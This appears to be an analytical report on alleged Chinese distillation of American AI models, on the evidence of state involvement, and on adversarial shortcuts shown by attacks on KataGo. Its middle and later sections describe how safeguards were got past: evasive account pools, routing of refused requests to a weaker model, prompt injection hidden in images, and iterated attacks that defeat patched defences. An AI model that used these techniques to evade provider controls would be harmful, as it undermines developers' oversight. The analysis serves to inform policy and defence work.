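OpenAI's memorandum to the House Select Committee on China is dated 12 February 2026, the same day as Google's report. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on abilities developed by American companies, and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). A Reuters story in The News quotes OpenAI's allegations that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately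 respond to Reuters. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, adds that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of relying on unauthorised resellers.

The dispute between the two companies began a year earlier, when DeepSeek released R1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, but declined to give details of the evidence when Fortune (2025) asked. The memorandum gives more detail about how DeepSeek's employees gained access. Code that collects answers is good evidence that someone intended to train on them, but it doesn't show how much the training improved the resulting model.

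### How much a student gains

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), the first careful study of the question, fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first because the fine-tuned models reproduced ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. On tests of knowledge and ability, however, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied data covered heavily. Increasing the data from 25 million to 150 million tokens brought essentially no improvement in a 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers concluded that a better starting model would help more than additional imitation.

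That result was fair for 2023, but it is weak evidence about a campaign in 2026. The copied answers were mostly short, with no long reasoning traces, and the student models were weak. Developers now also train the student with reinforcement learning after the imitation stage, so a student that has only learned the form of good reasoning can then learn which reasoning works.

DeepSeek's researchers provided strong evidence that copied reasoning can transfer ability. In the January 2025 paper that introduced R1, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. It scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The same starting model scored 47.0% when they instead trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning and no examples from R1. However, DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its complete reasoning traces. The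 Alibaba model was also far smaller than R1, so it had more to gain than a model already close to the best.

The same paper also contains evidence for the opposite side. DeepSeek trained another large model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without any reasoning examples to start from. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* cites this as proof that a developer can produce a reasoning model without a teacher, although the process was less efficient and the result "slightly wonky". More recently, Microsoft AI (2026) pre-trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated text and tried to remove any text generated by language models from its sources. The Zyphra essay is moderately sceptical that Microsoft caught all the reasoning traces, because so many are now on the internet. Even so, Microsoft clearly did not need a campaign against a competitor to get its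 model to reason. A company with less money and fewer chips might find it much harder to do the same.

Copying more data also brings diminishing returns. In Khilar's simulations, most of the gain came from little more than the first half of the answers. A real campaign can delay this by moving to new subjects, which may be one reason the campaigns that Anthropic and Google describe had such a wide range of targets.

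Results also depend on how well the teacher suits the student. Lambert reports that the leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have struggled to update their methods to use the strongest available models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected. *TraceForge* (2026) describes an experiment with reasoning traces in a style familiar to the student, because they came from its own family of models. In two comparisons, students trained on these traces scored 21 and 35 points higher than students trained on the reasoning and answers of Qwen-Max, the strongest model the researchers had permission to distil. When the questions and answers were held fixed, training on the familiar traces still gave scores 3.7 and 7.1 points higher than training on the teacher's own traces.

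A developer can therefore get good reasoning data without copying a leading model's reasoning, at least in some cases. The content of that data still needs a source, and *TraceForge* compares its traces to a lesson plan for delivering the strongest teacher's material. The paper weakens the assumption that a student model improves in proportion to the strength of the model it copies.

### Dependence or convenience

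Anthropic makes the strongest claim about how much distillation has helped, saying that the three companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress in April 2026 that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1, and cited DeepSeek's statement that it had used external data to improve the model. That data need not have come from OpenAI, so the statement is weaker evidence than the memorandum. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, is more cautious. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes him as calling distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

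Lambert accepts that Anthropic has good reason to be concerned, and that a developer without an established training process for some skill can quickly gain a great deal by distilling it from another model. But he does not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training results. His main argument is that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the student's own attempts, which another model's attempts can't replace. The companies have to build and run that part themselves, and their published research shows that they do it very well.

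In his later article, Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for much more of the improvement over the base model before developers expanded reinforcement learning, so copied answers mattered more then. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late for two of the strongest Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, to have been trained on its answers, though it could help their successors. Earlier Claude models could still have contributed to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

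Western developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have human experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* calls this distillation from humans, and sees no reason why Chinese developers couldn't hire experts at home. They use models instead because models are much cheaper and less trouble, and Zyphra does the same. Interconnected, a technology blog, similarly expects that losing access to the models would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies, which have data from their own products.

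Alibaba is one of those large companies, and Anthropic accuses it of the largest campaign so far. This does not refute the argument, because a company may make heavy use of something cheap that it could replace. The size of a campaign shows how much its organiser wanted the answers at the price it paid, and fraudulent accounts with a reseller can be a cheap way to get them.

Anthropic and Lambert mainly disagree about how long a company would take to develop the same skills without distillation. Suppose that distillation saves a company four months on a new skill. Anthropic could reasonably say that the company's progress depends on extraction, because new models appear every few weeks and a four-month delay would leave it uncompetitive. Lambert could just as reasonably say that the company would have developed the skill anyway. Estimates in months from both sides would resolve much of the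 argument over whether distillation is "significant" or "not crucial", but neither side has the data to make them.

When a developer queries Claude, Anthropic's computers produce the answer, so a company with few chips can use a competitor's API to get the benefit of more. Lambert thinks this is probably why Chinese companies have become inventive at distillation, since getting access to a banned API is easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. Anthropic argues that extraction on this scale itself requires advanced chips, and that restricting their export therefore limits both distillation and ordinary training. Anthropic supports export controls and has an interest in this conclusion. The two arguments are compatible, because a company can use a competitor's computers to generate its data and still need a lot of computation to train the student model.

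tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) take a position in between. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, they call the influence of distillation "plausibly significant" and list it alongside smuggled chips, espionage, purchased reinforcement-learning tasks and the everyday help that Chinese researchers get from American models. They single out distillation partly because they think it is easier to fix than the others, which is a good reason for a government to deal with it first but not evidence that it contributes most.

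### What outsiders cannot measure

Measuring the gain would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, and comparing the results. Only the company that ran the campaign has the model, the data and the training process, and it has no reason to publish the results if it obtained the data by fraud. The provider cannot see how the company used the answers or what it collected from other providers. Just Security argues for sanctions but concedes that the gain from any particular campaign is difficult to measure from outside.

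Public benchmarks can't settle the matter either. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. It estimates that the gap fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. SCSP acknowledges that these figures cannot separate China's own engineering progress from gains due to distillation. Lambert says Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks also makes them look a little closer to the frontier than they are.

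A student model's habits also don't reliably show whether its developer queried the teacher. A model may call itself Claude because its developer collected Claude's answers to train it, or because its training data included Claude answers that other people had posted online. The developer may also have never queried Claude, but distilled an open model that had itself learned from Claude.

A sudden loss of access could serve as a rough natural experiment. If American companies shut the campaigns out, a slowdown in Chinese progress over the following months would support Anthropic's view, and no change would support Lambert's. Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down on distillation in the second half of 2026. But The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, published in December, reports that many Chinese developers have turned to Gemini,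 so they still have an American model to distill.

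## Whether states are behind the probing

On 23 April 2026 the White House sent US government agencies a memo about distillation. In the memo, which Lawfare quotes, the White House accused "foreign entities, principally based in China", which describes where the distillers are located. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported the same day that the administration had accused "China-backed actors", which implies that the Chinese state supports them.

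The claim that state actors use Western AI systems for reconnaissance and training data combines four premises, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Foreign organisations query Western models systematically.
- They keep the answers as training data.
- A state directs, funds or knowingly tolerates this.
- States also probe the models to map their weaknesses and safeguards.

There is strong evidence that adversaries query deployed models and train their own models on the outputs. The evidence of state involvement supports the claim that states know about this and tolerate it much better than the claim that they direct it. There is very little evidence about states probing models to map their weaknesses.

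Using AI for reconnaissance of other targets is misuse, but it isn't evidence that states probe the models themselves. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Temp.HEX, a China-based group, used Gemini to compile information about individuals in Pakistan and separatist organisations in several countries. Similarly, Anthropic banned an account for gathering intelligence on American directed-energy weapons.

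### Querying models and keeping the answers

Anthropic's September 2026 report accuses seven Chinese developers of further distillation campaigns, the largest by Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Helen Toner, who leads a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies extract capabilities from American models. She relied largely on disclosures by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so her testimony is an expert's opinion of their evidence rather than separate evidence.

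Chinese researchers have provided separate evidence by publishing their methods. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, having a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and further training one of Alibaba's models on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate programming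 agents.

These papers confirm, independently of American companies' logs, that Chinese organisations query American models and train on the answers. They don't confirm the use of fraudulent accounts or the scale of the alleged campaigns, which is far larger than 5,000 answers. Some of this work may also be unobjectionable. Toner points out that academics commonly distil commercial models, and that people in the field largely accept this if the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor. But Alibaba sells competing models, and OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop such models.

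Anthropic learned more than a provider usually can about how companies used its model's answers, because some of them also used Claude for later steps in training their own models. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, sent reasoning traces it had collected from Claude back to Claude to clean them up for training. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Both activities are hard to explain unless the companies were training on Claude's answers, although only Anthropic has seen the requests.

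Evidence from the finished models is weaker. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, cites a study led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who bypassed Chinese models' usual self-descriptions and asked about their origins. Alibaba's Qwen-Max said it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it. These answers could come from text that other people had posted online, as with other models that misidentify themselves. Cheung also mentions US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. That would be better evidence if the government published the tests.

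### From an account to an organisation, and from there to a state

An investigator at a provider starts by trying to work out which accounts belong together. In its first investigation, Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. Alibaba took more care to hide its accounts, according to Anthropic. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and after Anthropic banned them the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it would have been wrong to attribute all their traffic to Alibaba.

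Investigators can look in the requests themselves for clues to which organisation sent them. An engineer who asks Claude to debug internal software may paste in the names of servers, projects or colleagues. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its internal infrastructure for building models, and the details in such requests are much harder to disguise than an email address. A company can also hide its ownership of a proxy service. Anthropic says that MiniMax set one up through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as a sign that MiniMax set it up to collect those models' answers.

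Linking a company to a government takes another kind of evidence, such as an order, a contract, a payment or a report to an official. These don't normally pass through an API. Intelligence agencies might have such evidence, but they rarely publish it because that could expose their sources.

Investigators who track hackers often infer a government's involvement from the choice of targets. Anthropic attributes GTG-20006, a group that attacked Ukrainian government organisations, to Russian espionage partly because its targets and methods fit, and partly because other investigators had published matching findings about a group called Midnight Blizzard. Inferring involvement from targets doesn't work well for distillation, because any AI company might want a collection of coding tasks.

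Anthropic warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind a cyber operation, because AI lets individuals do what used to take a skilled team. Yet in the directed-energy weapons case, the company judged from the breadth and sophistication of the research that the account's user had "state-grade tradecraft". AI can presumably also let one researcher do the work of a team, so the breadth and sophistication of the research are poor evidence that a government was involved.

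People outside the companies and agencies can't examine the accounts or requests, but they can read the published research, compare accusations from different sources, and check whether the dates make sense. They could also help test some accusations. For example, Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. An outsider could send Kimi a distinctive question, but would need Anthropic's help to find out whether it reached Claude.

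### The September 2026 advisory

The most detailed government accusation is a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) lists it as AA26-251A, dated 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The models include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

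According to the agencies, the companies send requests through several routes at once, including the developers' own APIs, cloud companies and proxy services, and switch automatically when one is blocked. They save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development, not a supplement. Scale alone doesn't show that. Toner had told the Senate in April that public information did not show how significant distillation was, and that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up.

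The total of "billions" is plausible, but it is vague and gives only a low minimum. At just 100 tokens per exchange, the exchanges Anthropic counted for Alibaba alone would come to about 15 billion tokens, and most would have been much longer.

Anthropic's September report covers five of the six companies the agencies accused, all except StepFun, and also accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap is weaker evidence than two independent investigations would be, because Anthropic shares intelligence about such campaigns with the authorities, and the agencies may have based some of their accusations on it.

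The agencies' dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. DeepSeek could not have queried any of these three through a public service by mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list.

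The agencies may have meant the whole V3 series. DeepSeek revised both models after their first release, and it released V3.1 and V3.2 in the second half of 2025. In that case, most of the list makes sense and only the end date would be wrong. The error doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent, but the list gives no evidence for individual models, so a reader can't tell whether the dates, the models or both are wrong.

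The list for Moonshot has problems too. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI published for anyone to download and use, so training on its answers would not extract anything OpenAI had restricted. It also counts Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana separately, although both names refer to the same Google model.

A more serious discrepancy concerns Claude Fable 5. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from it to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late for that. Anthropic, which runs Fable 5, says only one case in its September report involved Fable or its more powerful Mythos models, and it describes Zhipu, not Moonshot, trying to distil Fable. In its account of Moonshot, the forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus models. At least one of the two accounts is incomplete, and the agencies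 may have sources that Anthropic lacks, including inside the proxy services.

The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and later repeat the point in similar words. They do not explain in either place how they know this, or accuse the government of ordering or paying for the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies' position is that Chinese leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

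### Nationality, awareness, funding and direction

A government can have several relationships to a distillation campaign:

| Relationship | Meaning | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | The organisation is based in the country | Company records, staff, network addresses |
| Awareness | Officials know about the campaign | Briefings, intercepted messages, or public accusations they could not have missed |
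| Toleration | Officials know, could stop it and choose not to | Awareness, plus a failure to use powers they have |
| Funding | The state pays for the campaign | A grant or contract for that work, not just a subsidy to the company |
| Direction | The state decides that the campaign should happen | An order, a plan that names the targets, or officials running the work |

Chinese officials have certainly heard about the alleged probing by now. American officials raised it with Chinese regulators at a meeting in July 2026, according to Reuters, and China's commerce ministry publicly responded to similar accusations the same month. It is unclear whether Chinese officials knew before the accusations, and how much they knew about particular campaigns. The agencies' assessment that they were "likely" aware would be informative if it refers to that earlier knowledge, but the agencies don't say when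 the awareness began.

It is reasonable to infer from the July meeting that the Chinese government tolerates distillation. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side had defended it as a standard technique, said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, and made no concrete commitments. Still, Chinese officials may believe there is nothing they need to stop. Distillation is not itself illegal, and a breach of Anthropic's terms of service is primarily a dispute between Anthropic and the company that agreed to them. Anthropic also alleges fraud with stolen credit cards, and tolerating that would be harder to excuse.

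Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, mainly to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. A factory could follow this advice by distilling a Chinese model with its developer's permission. The documents are therefore evidence that the state supports distillation, but they would support the accusation against Beijing only if officials expected companies to distil American models without permission.

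Few of the documents that Reuters describes in detail come from the state. None of the three research projects that used American models' answers was military. One came from a public university, one from Alibaba, and one from the same university together with Meituan.

Cheung, who reviewed dozens of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found some by military authors. Members of a People's Liberation Army (PLA) unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models to summarise computer code. They reported no significant difference in quality between the smaller models' summaries and GPT-3.5's. Based on the unit's number, Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. Researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, to train a model on answers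 from OpenAI's InstructGPT. They had InstructGPT write eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand.

The state was directly involved in these cases, because the military or police took part in the work. But the projects were modest, and they used models that OpenAI has long since replaced. The missile force's tool for summarising code, for example, is ordinary office software. Cheung rightly argues that the papers show a minimum of what the PLA can do now, because Chinese journals publish work one to two years after researchers do it. But the papers don't show that the PLA was involved in the millions of exchanges that American companies attribute to Alibaba or Moonshot.

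Cheung also argues that China's policy of military-civil fusion removes the boundary between civilian laboratories and the defence establishment. The policy does make it easier for the PLA to benefit from a company's work, but it does not prove that the state started a particular campaign. If it did, every Chinese company would have to be treated as part of the state, and no evidence about a particular company could count against state involvement.

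Cheung's evidence also needs checking paper by paper. He says that in at least one case, researchers explicitly aimed to conceal a model's origins, and he cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as work on evading detection in distillation attacks. "A Knowledge Distillation-Based Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning" addresses a different problem. In federated learning, several parties train a model together without pooling their data, and a backdoor is a hidden fault that one of them plants in the model. The paper uses distillation to hide that fault, not to copy somebody else's model and hide where the copy came from.

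### Evidence that companies act on their own account

Google's Threat Intelligence Group traced attempts to extract Gemini to companies and researchers around the world, and *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (Google, 2026) calls extraction "a type of corporate espionage". A government could still be working through a company, since an investigator would see only the company's name. But if businesses in many countries try to extract models, a commercial motive is enough to explain why Chinese ones do it.

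The way the Chinese companies handled their own customers' data also counts against state direction. Anthropic says a user probably affiliated with the PLA asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of one person, from an archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, passed the material on to Claude. DeepSeek also passed on requests from engineers building a system for a Chinese police bureau, and from someone working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. That data included live passwords to a government database.

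A government directing these campaigns would have had strong reason to keep its military and police data away from an American company. Perhaps one office approved the campaigns and the others didn't know, or nobody in government knew about the forwarding. Either way, Moonshot and DeepSeek seem to have put their need for training data ahead of protecting state secrets. The PLA and the police appear in Anthropic's report as customers, so the references to them are not evidence that either was in charge.

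Some people who use Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it have state funding. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A biologist on a government grant who asks Claude for help with an experiment isn't collecting training data for a distillation campaign.

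The campaigns still matter to governments, because the PLA can use a distilled model whether or not the Chinese government asked for it. Cheung worries most that such models will end up in military and surveillance systems without the original developer's safeguards. That could happen through an ordinary purchase or a free download.

### What the Chinese government and companies have said

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations in general terms. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claims in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The following month, the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily expressed much the same view in the headline *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026).

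The longest reply came from China's Ministry of Commerce on 27 July, after American officials had threatened sanctions. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis and amounted to a double standard. It also said the accusers had ignored the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. That argument is weak because a short interval is compatible with fast copying as well as independent research. MiniMax redirected its collection to a new Claude model within a day.

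The ministry added that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named none. This may well be true, and it would support the charge of a double standard if the Americans had also used fake accounts or broken the developers' terms. But many Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone who distils such a model may be breaking no rule. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the statement, since the ministry treats the accusation of distillation as a smear against Chinese companies while describing the practice as common in the United States.

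After the September advisory, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's AI was the result of technological self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that neither the ministry nor the companies had publicly disputed the allegations about individual companies or the description of how they routed their requests. The dates given for DeepSeek would have been easy to dispute. A company under threat of sanctions may have been advised to say nothing, so silence is not an admission, but without a detailed reply outsiders have only one side's account of the campaigns.

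The commerce ministry is right that the American government has published little evidence, especially of state involvement, on which the agencies offer only a one-line judgement. The complaint is much weaker against the claim that Chinese organisations train on American models' answers, because Chinese researchers have described the practice in their own papers.

### Do states map weaknesses and safeguards?

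A state with no interest in copying an opponent's AI might still want to know how it fails. If an army relies on a model to sort reconnaissance photographs, its enemy would like to know which images the model misreads. An intelligence service might also want to learn which requests a commercial model refuses, so that its hackers can plan around the refusals.

Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the government-backed hacking groups or propaganda operations that it tracks. This is the best public evidence against the idea that states are behind the probing, because Google tracks many such groups and can see their activity on its own services. But the finding covers only those groups. A military laboratory that queried a model through an ordinary account would not appear under the name of a known hacking group, and its questions might not look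 like an attack.

The state-backed groups in Google's and Anthropic's reports mostly wanted help with code, research and phishing, and safeguards were obstacles to that work. GTG-20006 systematically tested its malware against security products, so state hackers are already familiar with learning an opponent's defences through repeated trials. Anthropic doesn't describe the group doing the same to Claude.

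Companies provide clearer examples of probing safeguards, which they do to get training data. One unnamed laboratory sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory used the techniques that worked in a larger distillation campaign. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's computer security skills, found that Fable's safeguards were spoiling the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies also check the quality of the answers they receive to detect countermeasures.

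A platform that Anthropic discovered in May 2026 is more closely tied to state interests. It gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and other models. Many of them were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. The platform's developers changed it to send requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them, and wrote a test to check that this routing worked. They needed to know which requests Claude would refuse, and researchers at state institutions benefited from that knowledge. Anthropic does not say that a government ordered the work.

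Chinese military and defence researchers have also written about attacks on AI models. The most relevant study in Cheung's review is a case of state-linked probing of Western models. Researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, one of seven Chinese universities with close ties to the defence industry, hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships and showed them to GPT-4o and two versions of Claude. The models reportedly obeyed the commands, a weakness with an obvious military use.

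However, Cheung's footnote for this experiment cites a paper about watermarks. The study he describes is probably "Prompt injection attack and defense for visual language models in military command systems", which he lists in another note. As that title indicates, the researchers were also interested in defence. An army that plans to put such models in its own command systems needs to know whether an enemy could take them over with a painted sign, and GPT-4o and Claude would be convenient to test for that purpose.

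Cheung describes three other military studies:

- Academics at the PLA's Army Engineering University surveyed ways of getting past safeguards and proposed training small, fast models to carry out such attacks continuously. They wrote that these tools work very well against commercial models with strong safety training.
- Researchers from two PLA universities and an undisclosed unit distilled several models into a stand-in for a model whose parameters they could not see, and then developed attacks on the stand-in. The money came from a project on the security of military data.
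- Authors affiliated with the PLA's Cyberspace Force and its Information Engineering University studied how to remove watermarks from a student model while keeping what it had learned from the teacher.

Cheung believes the research with the stand-in was meant to develop tools for distillation. The paper's title, "Black-box attack method based on improved knowledge distillation", suggests instead that distillation was a way to prepare attacks. An attacker can test inputs on a copy without alerting the real model's owner, then use the ones that work against the real model. That makes the study more relevant to mapping weaknesses than Cheung's reading implies, but he doesn't say in his summary which models the researchers distilled or whether they tried the attacks on any American service.

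Published papers like these show that people in the PLA understand the methods. They are poor evidence of a secret programme, because researchers in many countries publish similar work and an agency that had found a valuable weakness would want to keep it secret. There is no public evidence that any state has made a sustained effort to map the weaknesses of a deployed Western model.

That absence is only mildly reassuring. A distillation campaign needs so many answers that its traffic eventually attracts attention, but someone looking for weaknesses may learn a good deal from a few hundred well-chosen questions, and the provider would probably take the sender for a security researcher or a curious customer. A foreign agency can also privately test models with published parameters, and may find weaknesses that affect models it can only query.

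## Failures, shortcuts and fake defences that repeated testing reveals

A fraud detector that approves a forged invoice has made one mistake. If the forger sends variations and finds that the detector approves anything with a certain layout, they can design more forgeries without testing each one. If the detector's owner responds by blocking only the original invoice, the detector looks fixed because that forgery now fails, but the forger can still use the layout.

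The approved invoice is a failure, meaning a wrong output for a particular input. The layout is a shortcut, which explains many related failures. The block is a fake defence because it reassures the owner without stopping the forger. An adversary can find a failure with a single query, but usually has to send many queries, changing one feature of the input at a time, to find a shortcut. They have to try an attack that the owner didn't test to find a fake defence.

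### Why models learn shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail in more demanding conditions, such as real use. They give the example of a captioning program that described a green hillside as grazing sheep. Photographs of sheep usually show grass and hills, so a program that recognises hillsides gets most of its captions right. Test photographs from the same source have the same bias, so a high score doesn't show whether the program has learned to recognise sheep or hillsides. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) notes that developers cannot easily remove a shortcut while their data share such a bias.

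An adversary can learn from one wrong caption how the program handles one photograph, but knowing the shortcut lets them predict how it will handle others. The program will probably report sheep on other empty hillsides, and it may overlook sheep in a car park. If the developer corrects a single failure, the adversary can easily make another.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

Experiments with the board game Go show this on a larger scale. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. KataGo, a free program published in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and the program then searches ahead. Search is measured in "visits" per move,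 and a few hundred are more than enough for superhuman play.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program only to beat KataGo. This attacker started with random parameters, played against fixed copies of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. It first faced early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. It could query KataGo's network about any position to predict KataGo's replies, but could not read the network's parameters. Customers of a commercial model have similar access, though few providers would allow so many queries.

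The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games. If testing had stopped there, the defence would have appeared to work.

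The researchers trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and it found a different weakness. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the attack. The attacker forms a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker then encircles the ring and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them. For most of the game, its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

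This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo that searched with 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker was not a good Go player. It lost to amateurs, and *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that even a novice on the research team beat it convincingly.

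People could use the weakness too. One of the researchers, a strong player, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. The attacker needed a huge number of queries to find the weakness, but a person could learn it from game records and use it without querying KataGo's network.

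### What the ring explains

Each lost game is a failure, and the ring suggests what shortcut caused it. David Wu, who created KataGo, tested many positions that KataGo misjudged. When he changed a position so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a closed ring, the error disappeared, even if he kept the other important features. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activity differed sharply in a few parts of one layer.

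Wu thinks the network learned a way of counting liberties that fails on rings. KataGo's network was convolutional, so at each step a point on the board exchanges information only with its immediate neighbours. The network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works if the group has ends. In a closed ring the total can keep going round, so the network may count the same liberties twice. A ring with four liberties would seem to have eight and look safer than it is.

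Self-play did little to train the network in a better method. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one in 1,000 games, but a player who knows the shortcut can try to build one in every game. The rarity also helps explain why nobody is known to have exploited the weakness before 2022, although many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for practice and analysis.

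### Defended versions lose too

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began including training games that started from positions already containing rings, at first 0.08% of the total. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

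In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences by training new attackers against each one.

| Program | Weakness used | Attacker's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no training on rings | Ring | 97.3% | 4,096 |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on rings | Ring | 47% | 4,096 |
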